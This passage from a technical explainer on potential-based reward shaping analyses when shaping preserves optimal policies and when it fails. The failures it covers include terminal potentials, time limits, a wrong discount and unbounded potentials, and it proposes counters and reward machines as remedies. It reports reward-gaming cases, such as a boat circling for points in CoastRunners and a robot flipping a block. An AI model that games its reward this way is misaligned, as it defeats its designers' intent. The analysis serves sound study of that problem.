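| Goes straight to the goal | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Does one lap, then goes to the goal | 0.96 | 9.04 | 10 |
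| Does ten laps, then goes to the goal | 6.34 | 3.66 | 10 |
| Circles forever | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The trip to the goal is worth 10 points of shaping reward whenever the agent sets out. Taking a lap first earns 0.96 points but delays the trip by ten steps, which lowers its present value to 9.04 points. The total shaping reward is 10 points either way, so the better route depends only on the base reward. If the goal has a base reward and the lap has none, going straight to the goal is better, because a lap delays that reward as well.

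With a positive potential, the signs are reversed. If Φ(s) is +10, each lap loses 0.96 points. This loss gives the agent no extra reason to finish, because the total shaping reward is −10 whether it goes straight to the goal or circles forever.

A designer looking for profitable cycles therefore has to add up the base reward alone over a lap, or compare the lap with what the agent could earn by doing something else. Checking whether the lap's total shaped reward is positive isn't enough.

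### Whether any other shaping reward is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment. More precisely, if F is not potential-based, then for some combination of transitions and base reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it (*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, 2021).

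The proof constructs such an environment from three states. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a version for games with several players, and the case with one player works as follows. From s₁, the agent can go directly to s₃, where it stays, or go there through s₂. Suppose it earns no shaping reward for staying in s₃. The difference in shaping reward between the detour and the direct route is

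Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃) − F(s₁,s₃)

Δ is always zero with potential-based shaping, but any other kind of shaping makes it nonzero for some states. Suppose the base reward is Δ/2 for the direct step from s₁ to s₃ and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2. But the detour earns Δ more shaping reward, so with shaping the detour is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the agent should take the detour, but shaping makes it take the direct route.

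For instance, a designer might add 3 points for stepping from s₁ to s₂ and no other shaping reward, so Δ is 3. The direct step has a base reward of 1.5 points. The agent should go directly, but it takes the detour for 3 points. This happens without any repetition, so loops are only one way a shaping reward can change the best policy.

This converse implies only that a harmful environment exists, so a bonus that is not potential-based may still be safe in a particular designer's environment. For example, a bonus of just 1.5 points for each forward step of the bicycle is not potential-based, but the rider still does best to go to the goal.

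But that safety depends on details of the environment. Suppose a slope lets the rider roll from the fourth place back to the first in a single step. Three steps forward gain 1.5 points in total and rolling back loses only 1, so the rider can gain half a point per lap. With potentials that rise by 1.5 at each place, rolling back would lose a further 4.5 points, and the lap would lose 4 points overall, as in the base task.

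The original proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about which transitions are possible, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. That is unrealistic for a robot or a grid, but Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out such jumps often doesn't make any other shaping reward safe. Their proof assumes only that, whenever two different next states are possible from the same state, the agent might be able to choose between them by its action. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, therefore still has to use potential-based shaping to be sure of preserving the optimal policies.

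The result of Jenner and colleagues still requires the shaping to leave the optimal policies unchanged for every possible base reward. It also covers only rewards added to R, so it excludes other changes that preserve the optimal policies, such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

### Which changes to a reward preserve what

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else is possible when the environment is fixed. They found that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ exactly when there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

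E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The old best actions must achieve it, and all other actions must fall short, but it doesn't matter by how much.

Potential-based shaping satisfies this condition and also keeps each shortfall the same. Without discounting, stepping back falls 2 points short of stepping forward in the base task, and the 1.5-point bonus for the bicycle reduces that shortfall to half a point.

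The size of the shortfall matters if the agent doesn't always choose the best action. A **Boltzmann-rational** policy chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on how far each action falls short of the best. At a temperature of 1, a rider following this policy is about 7.4 times as likely to step forward as back when the shortfall is 2 points, but only about 1.6 times as likely when the bonus cuts it to half a point. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged but makes this rider turn back much more often. Potential-based shaping would leave the odds at 7.4 to 1.

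The table below shows some of the results of Skalse and colleagues. The last column refers to moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

| Calculated from the reward | Unchanged by potential-based shaping? | Unchanged by multiplying all rewards by a positive number? | Unchanged by moving reward between outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
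| Boltzmann-rational policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q-values | No | No | Yes |
| Returns of complete runs | Only if Φ is zero in every starting state | No | No |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Only if Φ is the same in every starting state | Yes | No |

Potential-based shaping changes the Q-values but not the optimal policies, as the Bellman proof shows. It can also change which of two short stretches of behaviour has the higher return, because it adds γ^nΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the return of an n-step stretch from s to s′, and this amount depends on where the stretch stops. Someone who compared a single lap with a rest of zero steps would see that the lap earns an extra 0.96 points, but not that delaying the trip cancels them.

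The last column carries a less obvious risk if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the designer adds 10 points for the first and subtracts 10 for the second. The average is zero, so the optimal policies stay the same. If the environment later changes so that the action always leads to the first state, the agent earns an extra 10 points every time it takes that action. Skalse and colleagues show that after such changes to the transition probabilities, the average reward for the affected actions could take any value. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds after these changes, because neither proof relies on particular transition probabilities.

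### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora's main result gives another way to see why loops can't accumulate shaping reward. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and α determines how much of that difference the algorithm adds.

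Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward F as well as the base reward. The other never receives any shaping reward, but it starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Suppose both have had the same experiences and their tables have changed by the same amounts so far. Every entry in the second learner's table is then Φ(s) higher than the same entry in the first's. On the next step, the second learner's bracket is

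r + γ max (Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s,a) + Φ(s)) = r + F(s,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where Q refers to the first learner's table. The right-hand side is the first learner's bracket, so both tables change by the same amount again. Since they also start with the same total change, namely none, the changes stay equal throughout learning.

The learners behave alike too, provided that they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in the same state. Adding Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't affect those differences. This covers always choosing the action with the highest value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the usual method of choosing better actions with higher probability. (Wiewiora allows the first learner to start with any table, as long as the second starts with the same one plus Φ.)

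The second learner uses the potential only once, to set the initial values in its table. After that it receives only base rewards, so going round a loop can't earn it any more of the potential. The first learner behaves in exactly the same way, so it can't profit from repeated shaping rewards either.

Suppose every state on the lap that earned 0.96 points has a potential of −10 and the agent finds no base reward there. The learner with shaping receives 0.1 points per step, and its estimates rise from 0 towards 10. The learner without shaping starts at −10, which is too pessimistic because circling is worth 0, so its estimates rise towards 0 with experience. Both learners' estimates rise by 10 points and then stop.

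The equivalence also shows how a badly chosen potential can slow learning without changing the optimal policy. Wiewiora points out that in tasks where an agent has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates, it grows only polynomially in environments without randomness. An agent with a poor potential might therefore spend an impractically long time in a loop, even though the loop isn't profitable.

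For small environments, Wiewiora recommends putting the potential into the table's initial values and leaving the reward alone. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the equivalence to this tabular case, in which each state has its own entries. When there are too many states for a table, a designer may not be able to set the initial estimates directly, but can still calculate a potential for each state the agent visits and add the shaping reward.

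## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Policy invariance preserves whatever behaviour is optimal under the base reward, including a loop the designer never wanted. The proof also relies on conditions about how episodes end, which discount factor the shaping uses and how large the potential can grow, and these are easy to break in practice. Even if they all hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the optimal policy in the training time available.

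### A base reward that already pays for the loop

Whether the base reward was at fault in CoastRunners depends on whether the points were the base reward or a shaping reward. OpenAI treats them as the base reward, while Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind treat them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based.

Suppose a boat in the lagoon can either hit a target every ten steps forever or reach the finish line in fifty steps, hitting five targets at the same rate on the way. Each hit is worth 1 point and γ is 0.99. The designer can add a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the finish line, which is −50 at the start.

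| What the boat receives reward for | Return from finishing | Return from circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Hits, plus the potential | 53.8 | 59.6 |
| Finishing (5 points) | 3.1 | 0 |
| Finishing, plus hits | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Finishing, plus the potential | 53.1 | 50 |

By OpenAI's account, the base reward comes from the hits. The potential rewards the boat for moving towards the finish line, but it adds 50 points to the returns from both circling and finishing, so circling is still better by 5.8 points. A potential a thousand times larger would add 50,000 points to both and leave the difference unchanged, so the designer has to change the base reward to make finishing better.

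In DeepMind's account, the base reward is for finishing and the reward for hits is a faulty addition. The designer can then make finishing the better choice again by replacing the reward for hits with shaping based on the potential, but only if the agent receives a reward for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues say that finishing quickly was the intended goal, but OpenAI's post mentions no reward for it. Without one, the base reward would be zero everywhere and every policy would be optimal. Potential-based shaping would not change that, since finishing and circling would each earn 50 points.

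OpenAI's account therefore fits the training run better, and its suggested remedies fit it too: imitating human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Each changes what the agent learns to do, which a potential can't.

Krakovna and colleagues treat a badly specified final outcome as a separate cause of failure. In their example, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead. A potential might have helped the robot discover this sooner, but it couldn't have made stacking more rewarding than flipping.

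### Potential left over at the end of an episode

In an episode that ends after N steps in state s_N, the telescoping sum leaves γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, but it can influence γ^NΦ(s_N) by influencing where the episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. The agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can enter either final state in one step. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the state with no base reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped returns are 990 for the first state and 109.9 for the second.

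Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of the final state to zero. The two goals are then worth 0 and 100 again.

Two rules that sound similar to requiring a final potential of zero are not enough. Ng, Harada and Russell required the shaping reward to be zero for steps that start in a goal state, but this doesn't restrict the goal's potential, which affects the reward for the step into it. In an earlier thesis, Grześ proposed making the shaping reward for that last step zero, but the agent can then keep a reward for reaching the state before the goal. Suppose it must pass through a state with potential 1,000 to reach the worthless goal. It receives 990 points on entering that state and, if the last step has no shaping reward, keeps them. With a final potential of zero, the last step subtracts 1,000 points, which discounting reduces to 990, so it cancels the earlier gain.

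The remedy can make reaching the goal look like a punishment. In the bicycle example, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the goal's potential is set to zero, the rider loses 9 points of shaping reward on the final step. This cancels the 9 points gained on the way, so the direct route earns 97 points, the same as without shaping.

Without discounting, the final potential can be nonzero as long as it is the same in every final state. With discounting, a shared nonzero potential can still change the best policy, because its effect depends on when the episode ends. Suppose a goal has a base reward of 5 and a potential of −10, and γ is 0.99. Every policy receives −Φ(s₀), and entering the goal adds 5 + 0.99 × (−10) = −4.9, discounted by the time of arrival. The agent can avoid this loss by circling forever, even if the loop earns no base reward.

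Grześ shows that the problem also affects games with several agents. There the theorem is about Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In his example, two agents make two moves and can end with 10, 9 or −10 points. The −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, since either agent can do better by acting differently, but it becomes one if its final state has a large enough potential and all the others have none. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is enough.

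### Time limits

A time limit can turn almost any state into a final state. Grześ's rule therefore applies to the state where the episode times out as well as to the goal. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier in an episode.

Setting the potential to zero only at the goal can create an incentive to wait. Suppose the bicycle's goal is worth 5 points, steps are free and there is no discounting. Riding to the goal earns 5 points. Stopping in the fourth place until time runs out earns 9, because the rider keeps the points gained as the potential rose. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit as well removes those 9 points, so finishing is better again.

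Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that researchers commonly break training into finite episodes, so the guarantee often fails in practice. They also found a disadvantage in Grześ's remedy. If the only base reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that misses it has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether it ended two steps from the goal or forty. The agent still receives shaping rewards during the episode, but it can't use the total to judge how close it came.

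Cipollone and colleagues therefore leave the final potential in place and train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaping reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the base reward, and they keep its policy. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose. As long as every action keeps some chance of being tried, the second learner converges to the optimal policy, no matter how badly shaping has biased the first.

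In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues object that the two-learner method doubles the computation and is often unnecessary. They prove that in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. On a grid of eight rooms, a single learner with shaping outperformed the two-learner method.

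The theorem ranks only policies that reach the goal, so a rider who waits beside the goal could still get a better return. The theorem must also assume that all goals have the same potential, because both policies in Grześ's counterexample finish in time and so are among those it ranks. In the eight-room task, the potential came from solving a simplified map of the rooms. Such potentials are unlikely to be much larger than the goal's value, so waiting is unlikely to give a better return there.

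For tasks without a goal, Canonaco and colleagues show that a long enough time limit H preserves the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, it is enough that

γ^H [Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)] < V* − V**

where V* and V** are the expected returns of the best and second-best policies. The left-hand side is the most that the leftover potential and the rewards after the time limit could matter. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1, potentials of up to 100 and a gap of 1 point between the two policies, 528 steps are enough. Each tenfold reduction in the gap adds about 229 steps. The designer rarely knows the gap, and many training runs use shorter episodes.

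In some algorithms, the leftover potential is the only part of the shaping that has any effect. R-max, for example, plans with a learned model of the environment. It assigns the highest possible return to any state it hasn't sampled often enough, which encourages exploration there. Its plans end at these unknown states, so they count as final states. Grześ shows that if they all have zero potential, shaping doesn't affect exploration, however informative the potential is elsewhere. He recommends giving unknown states a potential of zero or more, with higher values for more promising ones, and keeping zero for the task's real final states once they are known.

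### A shaping reward with the wrong discount

A designer may leave γ out of the shaping reward and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain change in potential. This is an easy mistake to make when the environment has no discount of its own and the learner adds one, as in the DeepMind suite. We can split this reward into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part is correct potential-based shaping. The second is a reward for being in a state, paid at every step and proportional to its potential. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the total shaping reward is

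−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^tΦ(s_{t+1})

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent therefore gains by spending time in states with a high potential.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent starts in room A, which has a potential of 0 and gives a base reward of 0.5 points per step. It can move to room B, which has a potential of 100 and gives no base reward.

| Policy | Base return | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
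|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move to room B and stay | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both versions give the agent about 100 points for entering room B. The correct version then subtracts 1 point for every step the agent stays there, which cancels the gain over time. The undiscounted version subtracts nothing until the agent leaves.

The same mistake can make a loop profitable. If room A had no base reward, an agent that moved back and forth between the rooms would alternately gain and lose 100 points. Each loss comes one step after a gain, so it counts for 1 percent less, and the discounted total is about 50 points.

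Setting the final potential to zero doesn't correct this. Suppose the agent is next to a goal, in a state with potential 100. With the undiscounted version, the agent loses no shaping reward by waiting and 100 points by entering the goal, so it waits forever unless the goal is worth more than 100. With the correct version, it also loses 100 points by waiting forever, so any positive reward for reaching the goal is enough to make it enter.

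Grześ also notes that the shaping reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. A designer could make it do so by fitting it to the environment's transition probabilities, for instance so that every action in every state has the same expected shaping reward. But that requires knowledge of the environment that potential-based shaping normally doesn't need.

The same problem can appear when someone changes the learner's discount factor without updating the shaping. If the shaping uses a discount factor γ_F and the learner uses γ, the extra reward per step is (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′). Lowering the learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the agent an extra 9 points at every step that ends in a state with potential 100. Raising it to 0.999 subtracts 0.9 points at each such step, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the states that the designer considered most promising.

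### Potentials that grow without limit

Canonaco and colleagues note that the guarantee for runs that never end assumes a bounded potential. With infinitely many states, the potential may grow as fast as γ^T shrinks, in which case γ^TΦ(s_T) does not approach zero.

The guarantee can fail in an endless corridor with cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where γ is 0.9 and cell n has a potential of (10/9)^n. A step forward earns no shaping reward, because 0.9 × (10/9)^(n+1) equals (10/9)^n. The agent starts in cell 0, beside a goal that has a base reward of 0.5 and a potential of 0. Entering the goal earns 0.5 in base reward and loses 1 in shaping reward, for a total of −0.5. Walking down the corridor forever earns 0, because it puts off the loss of potential indefinitely, so the agent never enters the goal.

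If the potential doubled from each cell to the next, walking would have an infinite return. The first step would earn 0.8 points, and each later step would be worth 1.8 times the one before, even after discounting.

Slower growth is harmless if the run never ends and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a potential that rises by 1 per step leaves T × 0.99^T in the return after T steps, which eventually shrinks toward zero. But this term is still 36.6 points after 100 steps and only falls to about 0.04 by step 1,000, so it can be large if a time limit ends the run early. Without discounting, it never shrinks. If the potential is the number of bricks in a world where the agent can always make another, each new brick earns a point that the agent never has to give back.

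### What an agent learns in limited time

All the conditions so far affect which policy is optimal. Whether an agent finds that policy also depends on how its first estimates compare with the rewards it receives.

Canonaco and colleagues give a simple version of this for value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With shaping, the correct values are V*(s) − Φ(s), where V*(s) is the best return available from s in the base task. Shaping therefore reduces the number of sweeps needed to guarantee a given accuracy if the initial estimates are closer to V* − Φ than to V*.

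For example, suppose all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.99, and the largest value in V* is 100. About 690 sweeps are enough to bring every error below 0.1. A potential that is within 10 points of V* everywhere reduces this to about 460. A potential that is wrong by up to 1,000 points raises it to about 920, although the optimal policy is the same in all three cases.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shaping can fail even with a perfect potential. They set Φ to the optimal value function V* on a 25-by-25 grid, so the agent only had to find the action with a shaped reward of zero in each state. It still failed to converge within 100,000 steps when all its Q-values started at 1 or at −1. Starting them at zero worked much better.

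If all Q-value estimates start at Q_init, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. When the estimates start too high, the update lowers even an optimal action's estimate, so the agent keeps trying the others. When they start too low, the update can raise the estimate of a bad action, which the agent may then keep repeating.

Designers can't easily set the initial estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state adds b to the reward for every step between such states. To match the rewards to the initial estimates, they choose b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the usual base reward per step. The potential of final states remains zero, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

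One experiment used a grid with γ = 0.95 and three different initial estimates. When the only base reward was for reaching the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the initial estimate. With other values of b, its performance did not improve.

The results were less reliable when the agent lost 1 point per step. With initial estimates of zero, the matching value is b = 1, which lowers every non-final potential by 20. This shift cancels the penalty for each step but also adds 20 points whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. Some runs found the goal quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out, and these runs did not converge within the training budget.

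Those 20 points don't favour any policy, since every episode's total shaping reward includes them. But an agent that can't observe the time remaining may associate them with the place where it was when time ran out. Setting the final potential to zero preserved the optimal policy but also helped create a loop during training.

Müller and Kudenko also tested neural-network agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, shaping sped up learning when b was zero or negative, but performance was close to zero whenever b was positive. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 points when the episode ends. Episodes normally end because the pole has fallen, so the agent may have learned to associate falling with a large reward. In mountain car, where each step loses 1 point, b = 1 gave the best results, as the formula predicts, and agents did not get stuck at the time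 limit.

A potential can also discourage progress if it rises too slowly. On a 25-by-25 grid, the shortest route from corner to corner has 48 steps, so a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains 1/48 per step. At γ = 0.95, a step towards the goal from a state with potential Φ earns 0.95(Φ + 1/48) − Φ, which is negative once Φ is above 0.4. For more than half of the route, the agent loses shaping reward by moving in the right direction. It would lose more by turning back, but it has to try both directions to learn this. Müller and Kudenko avoid this problem with a potential that grows exponentially from 1 at the far corner to 32 at the goal. Each step forward then multiplies the potential by about 1.07, enough to outweigh the 5 percent discount.

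The choice of potential also made a large difference in an experiment in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). The system trains a task policy and a safe backup policy, and uses the backup's action instead of the task policy's when the risk is too high. The backup policy learns from a cost for breaking a safety rule, and Goodall and Belardinelli added potential-based shaping to this cost, not to the task reward. They took the potentials from a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress towards breaking the rule. One version solved the automaton as a planning problem, which gave higher potentials to states closer to a violation. The other used the number of steps needed to return to the automaton's initial state.

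Learning became less stable with the first potential and the system settled on a worse policy, whereas with the second, learning was more stable and reached the optimum. The difference was larger for QL-λ, an algorithm that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the task reward. With the first potential, it collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no task reward, while the second improved both safety and task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the delicate balance between reward and penalty in such algorithms.

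A fixed multiple of a potential-based reward is still potential-based, so in theory neither potential should have changed QL-λ's optimal policies. But this comparison used a single grid-world task and may not have met all the theorem's conditions. Episodes lasted 250 steps, and the potential may not have been zero when they ended. The second potential, which worked better, was also infinite in states where the agent had broken the rule.

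## Giving the reward a memory: counters, caps and once-only credit

When an agent has found a loop, its designer will usually want to give the reward only the first time. A reward function R(s,a,s′) defined on the ordinary state cannot express that rule, because it has only one value for each transition. In the bicycle example, the rider's move from the first place to the second has the same state, action and next state on the hundredth occasion as on the first, so the rider earns the bonus every time or never.

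Researchers call a reward **Markovian** if it depends only on the current transition, and non-Markovian if it also depends on what happened earlier. A reward given only the first time an event occurs is non-Markovian unless the state permanently shows that the event has happened, as when a target stays down after a hit. Otherwise, the designer can store a record of credited events alongside the ordinary state s. If the record is a count, n, the result is a **count-augmented state**, (s, n).

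### Flags that stay collected

Klassen describes a test environment in which Ng, Harada and Russell used an enlarged state. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state consists of the agent's position and the number of flags it has collected.

The agent needs this record too, because from the same cell it should head for the second flag if it has one flag and for the fourth if it has three. A policy based only on the agent's position would choose the same action in both cases.

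The potential in this task depends on n alone:

Φ(s) = −(5 − n − 0.5)t / 5

Here t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The formula divides the journey into five equal legs and assumes the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 10, the potential starts at −9 and rises by 2 with each flag. Walking back over where a flag used to be doesn't change n, so the agent can't earn those 2 points again.

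Because the order of the flags is fixed, n takes only five values before the goal. If the agent could collect the flags in any order, the state would have to record which ones it had. Four flags have 16 possible combinations, and twenty targets have more than a million. Giving credit once per target also requires a rule for deciding whether a target is the same one as before, which is harder when the agent can remake the target.

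### Reward machines and counters

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides a general way to write such records. A reward machine is a small set of states, connected by arrows, that is tracked alongside the environment. At each step, a labelling function detects named events, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", and the machine follows the arrow that matches them. The machine's current state determines how the agent can earn reward.

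In their main example, an agent has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets coffee. Reaching the office from u₁ earns 1 point and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration also ends it, with no points. Getting more coffee in u₁ has no effect.

A once-only credit for the lagoon also needs just three machine states, which we can call Open, Credited and Done. The machine starts in Open. When the boat first hits a target, it earns 1 point and the machine moves to Credited. Later hits earn no points and leave the machine in Credited. When the boat finishes the race, it earns the reward for finishing and the machine moves to Done from either Open or Credited. If nothing relevant happens, the machine stays in its current state.

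The boat's reward is not Markovian on the environment states alone, but it is Markovian on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected return in the task defined on these pairs as in the original task with the machine attached. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore work on the paired task, as long as the agent can observe the machine state.

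A reward that keeps a record of past events can still give credit for the same event more than once. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that earns 100 points for making sure its patient takes medicine after lunch. They write this condition as a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events, and translate it into an automaton whose state becomes part of the task's state. Once the patient has taken the medicine, the formula remains true, so the robot can earn another 100 points at every later step. To prevent this, they use a longer formula that is true only when the patient first takes the medicine.

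A reward machine also has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of what it can't express. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by adding counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero.

Their example takes place on a grid with letters on some cells. The agent can see the letter A a random number of times, N, before a B replaces it. The agent must then see B once and C N times. Each A adds 1 to the counter, B moves the machine to its second state, and each C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches zero, the agent earns 1 point and the episode ends.

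An unlimited counter would create infinitely many count-augmented states, so Bester and colleagues focus on episodes with a maximum length. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps and the counter rises by at most 1 per step, the counter can't exceed 200. With 100 cells and three machine states, there are still about 60,000 combined states, compared with 100 in the plain grid.

### Once, five times or without limit

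A counter can also cap a reward compactly. Without a counter, a reward machine that caps a reward at five credits needs a separate state for each number of credits already used. The first event can instead set a counter to four, the number of credits left, and each later credit subtracts one. When the counter reaches zero, further events earn nothing.

Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus keeps reward from accumulating but can still change which path the agent prefers. An example is the earlier case of a ten-step loop worth 1 point per lap and a goal fifty steps away. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points and γ is 0.99.

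| Credit for the loop | Best plan | Steps to the goal | Total return | Return from the goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go straight to the goal | 50 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Once | One lap, then the goal | 60 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Up to five times | Five laps, then the goal | 100 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Without limit | Circle forever | Never reaches it | 9.6 | 0 |

Once-only credit limits the waste to a single lap but doesn't make that lap less attractive. The goal must still be worth at least 15.6 points for the agent to skip the lap. To remove that lap too, the designer would have to reduce the credit. With a credit of half a point, the threshold falls to 7.8 points and the agent goes straight to the goal.

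A once-only bonus prevents repeated credit but can still distort the choice of route, even when it rewards a necessary step. Wang and colleagues' example of a typical bonus is 0.2 points for picking up a key. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point and either of two keys opens the door. One route reaches a key on step 5 and the goal on step 30. The other reaches a key on step 20 and the goal on step 28. With γ = 0.99 and no bonus, the second route has the higher discounted return, 0.762 compared with 0.747. The bonus adds 0.192 to the first route but only 0.165 to the second, where the agent receives it later. The first route then has the higher return, 0.939 compared with 0.928.

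The record must also last as long as the period over which the agent adds up its reward. In Wang and colleagues' system, the reward function's memory resets at the start of each episode. That is enough if the agent maximises its return within one episode. But if it maximises average reward over an endless series of episodes, it can earn the same credit repeatedly by starting new ones. An agent that earns a 1-point credit in four steps and then ends the episode by crashing averages 0.25 points per step. If it instead collects the credit and goes on to reach a 10-point goal, taking fifty steps in all, it averages only 0.22.

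### A potential that counts events

A cap limits how much the agent can gain from a loop. Potential-based shaping with a potential that depends on the count can remove the gain entirely, without a cap.

On the ordinary state, a lap is a cycle, so the potential is the same at the end as at the start. On the count-augmented state, a lap that includes a credited event is not a cycle. It starts in (s, n) and ends in (s, n + 1), and the potential can be higher each time. Suppose the designer sets

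Φ(s, n) = cn

so that each event adds c to the potential, wherever the agent is. The shaping reward follows directly from F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). On a step with an event, the count rises from n to n + 1, and the agent receives

γc(n + 1) − cn = γc − (1 − γ)cn

On any other step it receives

γcn − cn = −(1 − γ)cn

The agent therefore gains γc for each event, but at every step it also loses (1 − γ)c for each event already counted. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an event adds 0.99 points when it happens and subtracts 0.01 points at every later step.

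If the run never ends, the charges for one event, valued at the step after it, add up to

(1 − γ)c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c

They are worth γc when discounted back one step to the time of the event. The agent received the same amount, so each credit has a net value of zero.

The table shows this for an agent that circles the ten-step loop from the start, again with c = 1 and γ = 0.99. All points are discounted to the first step.

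| Steps taken | Events so far | Gained from events | Lost through the charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.00 | 2.34 | 3.66 |
| 200 | 20 | 8.19 | 5.51 | 2.68 |
| 500 | 50 | 9.40 | 9.07 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.46 | 9.45 | 0.00 |

The net column is γ^T·cn, the term that the telescoping sum leaves at the end of the path. It shrinks to zero because the count rises by at most 1 per step.

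Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero, so the penalty disappears and the agent receives c for each event and nothing for other steps. This is the plain event reward that caused the loops, but it now has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whether this shaping is safe depends entirely on the potential at the end of the episode. The shaping rewards add up to c times the number of events, and the agent keeps them unless the terminal potential is zero. Grześ requires it to be zero, which makes the last step subtract c for every event counted. The earlier task can serve as an example. It has a deadline of 200 steps, a goal 50 steps away worth 10 points, and no discounting.

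| Plan | Base reward | If the agent keeps the credits | If the last step takes them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fifteen laps, then the goal | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Twenty laps, never reaching the goal | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The two versions give identical rewards until the final step, so a designer who checked only the rule for ordinary steps could not tell which one was in use. Taking the credits back removes the incentive to do fifteen laps first, but it doesn't discourage them, because the base reward doesn't penalise delay. A run that never ends has no final step at which to take the credits back, as in the earlier example of the bricks.

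### Learning with a count in the state

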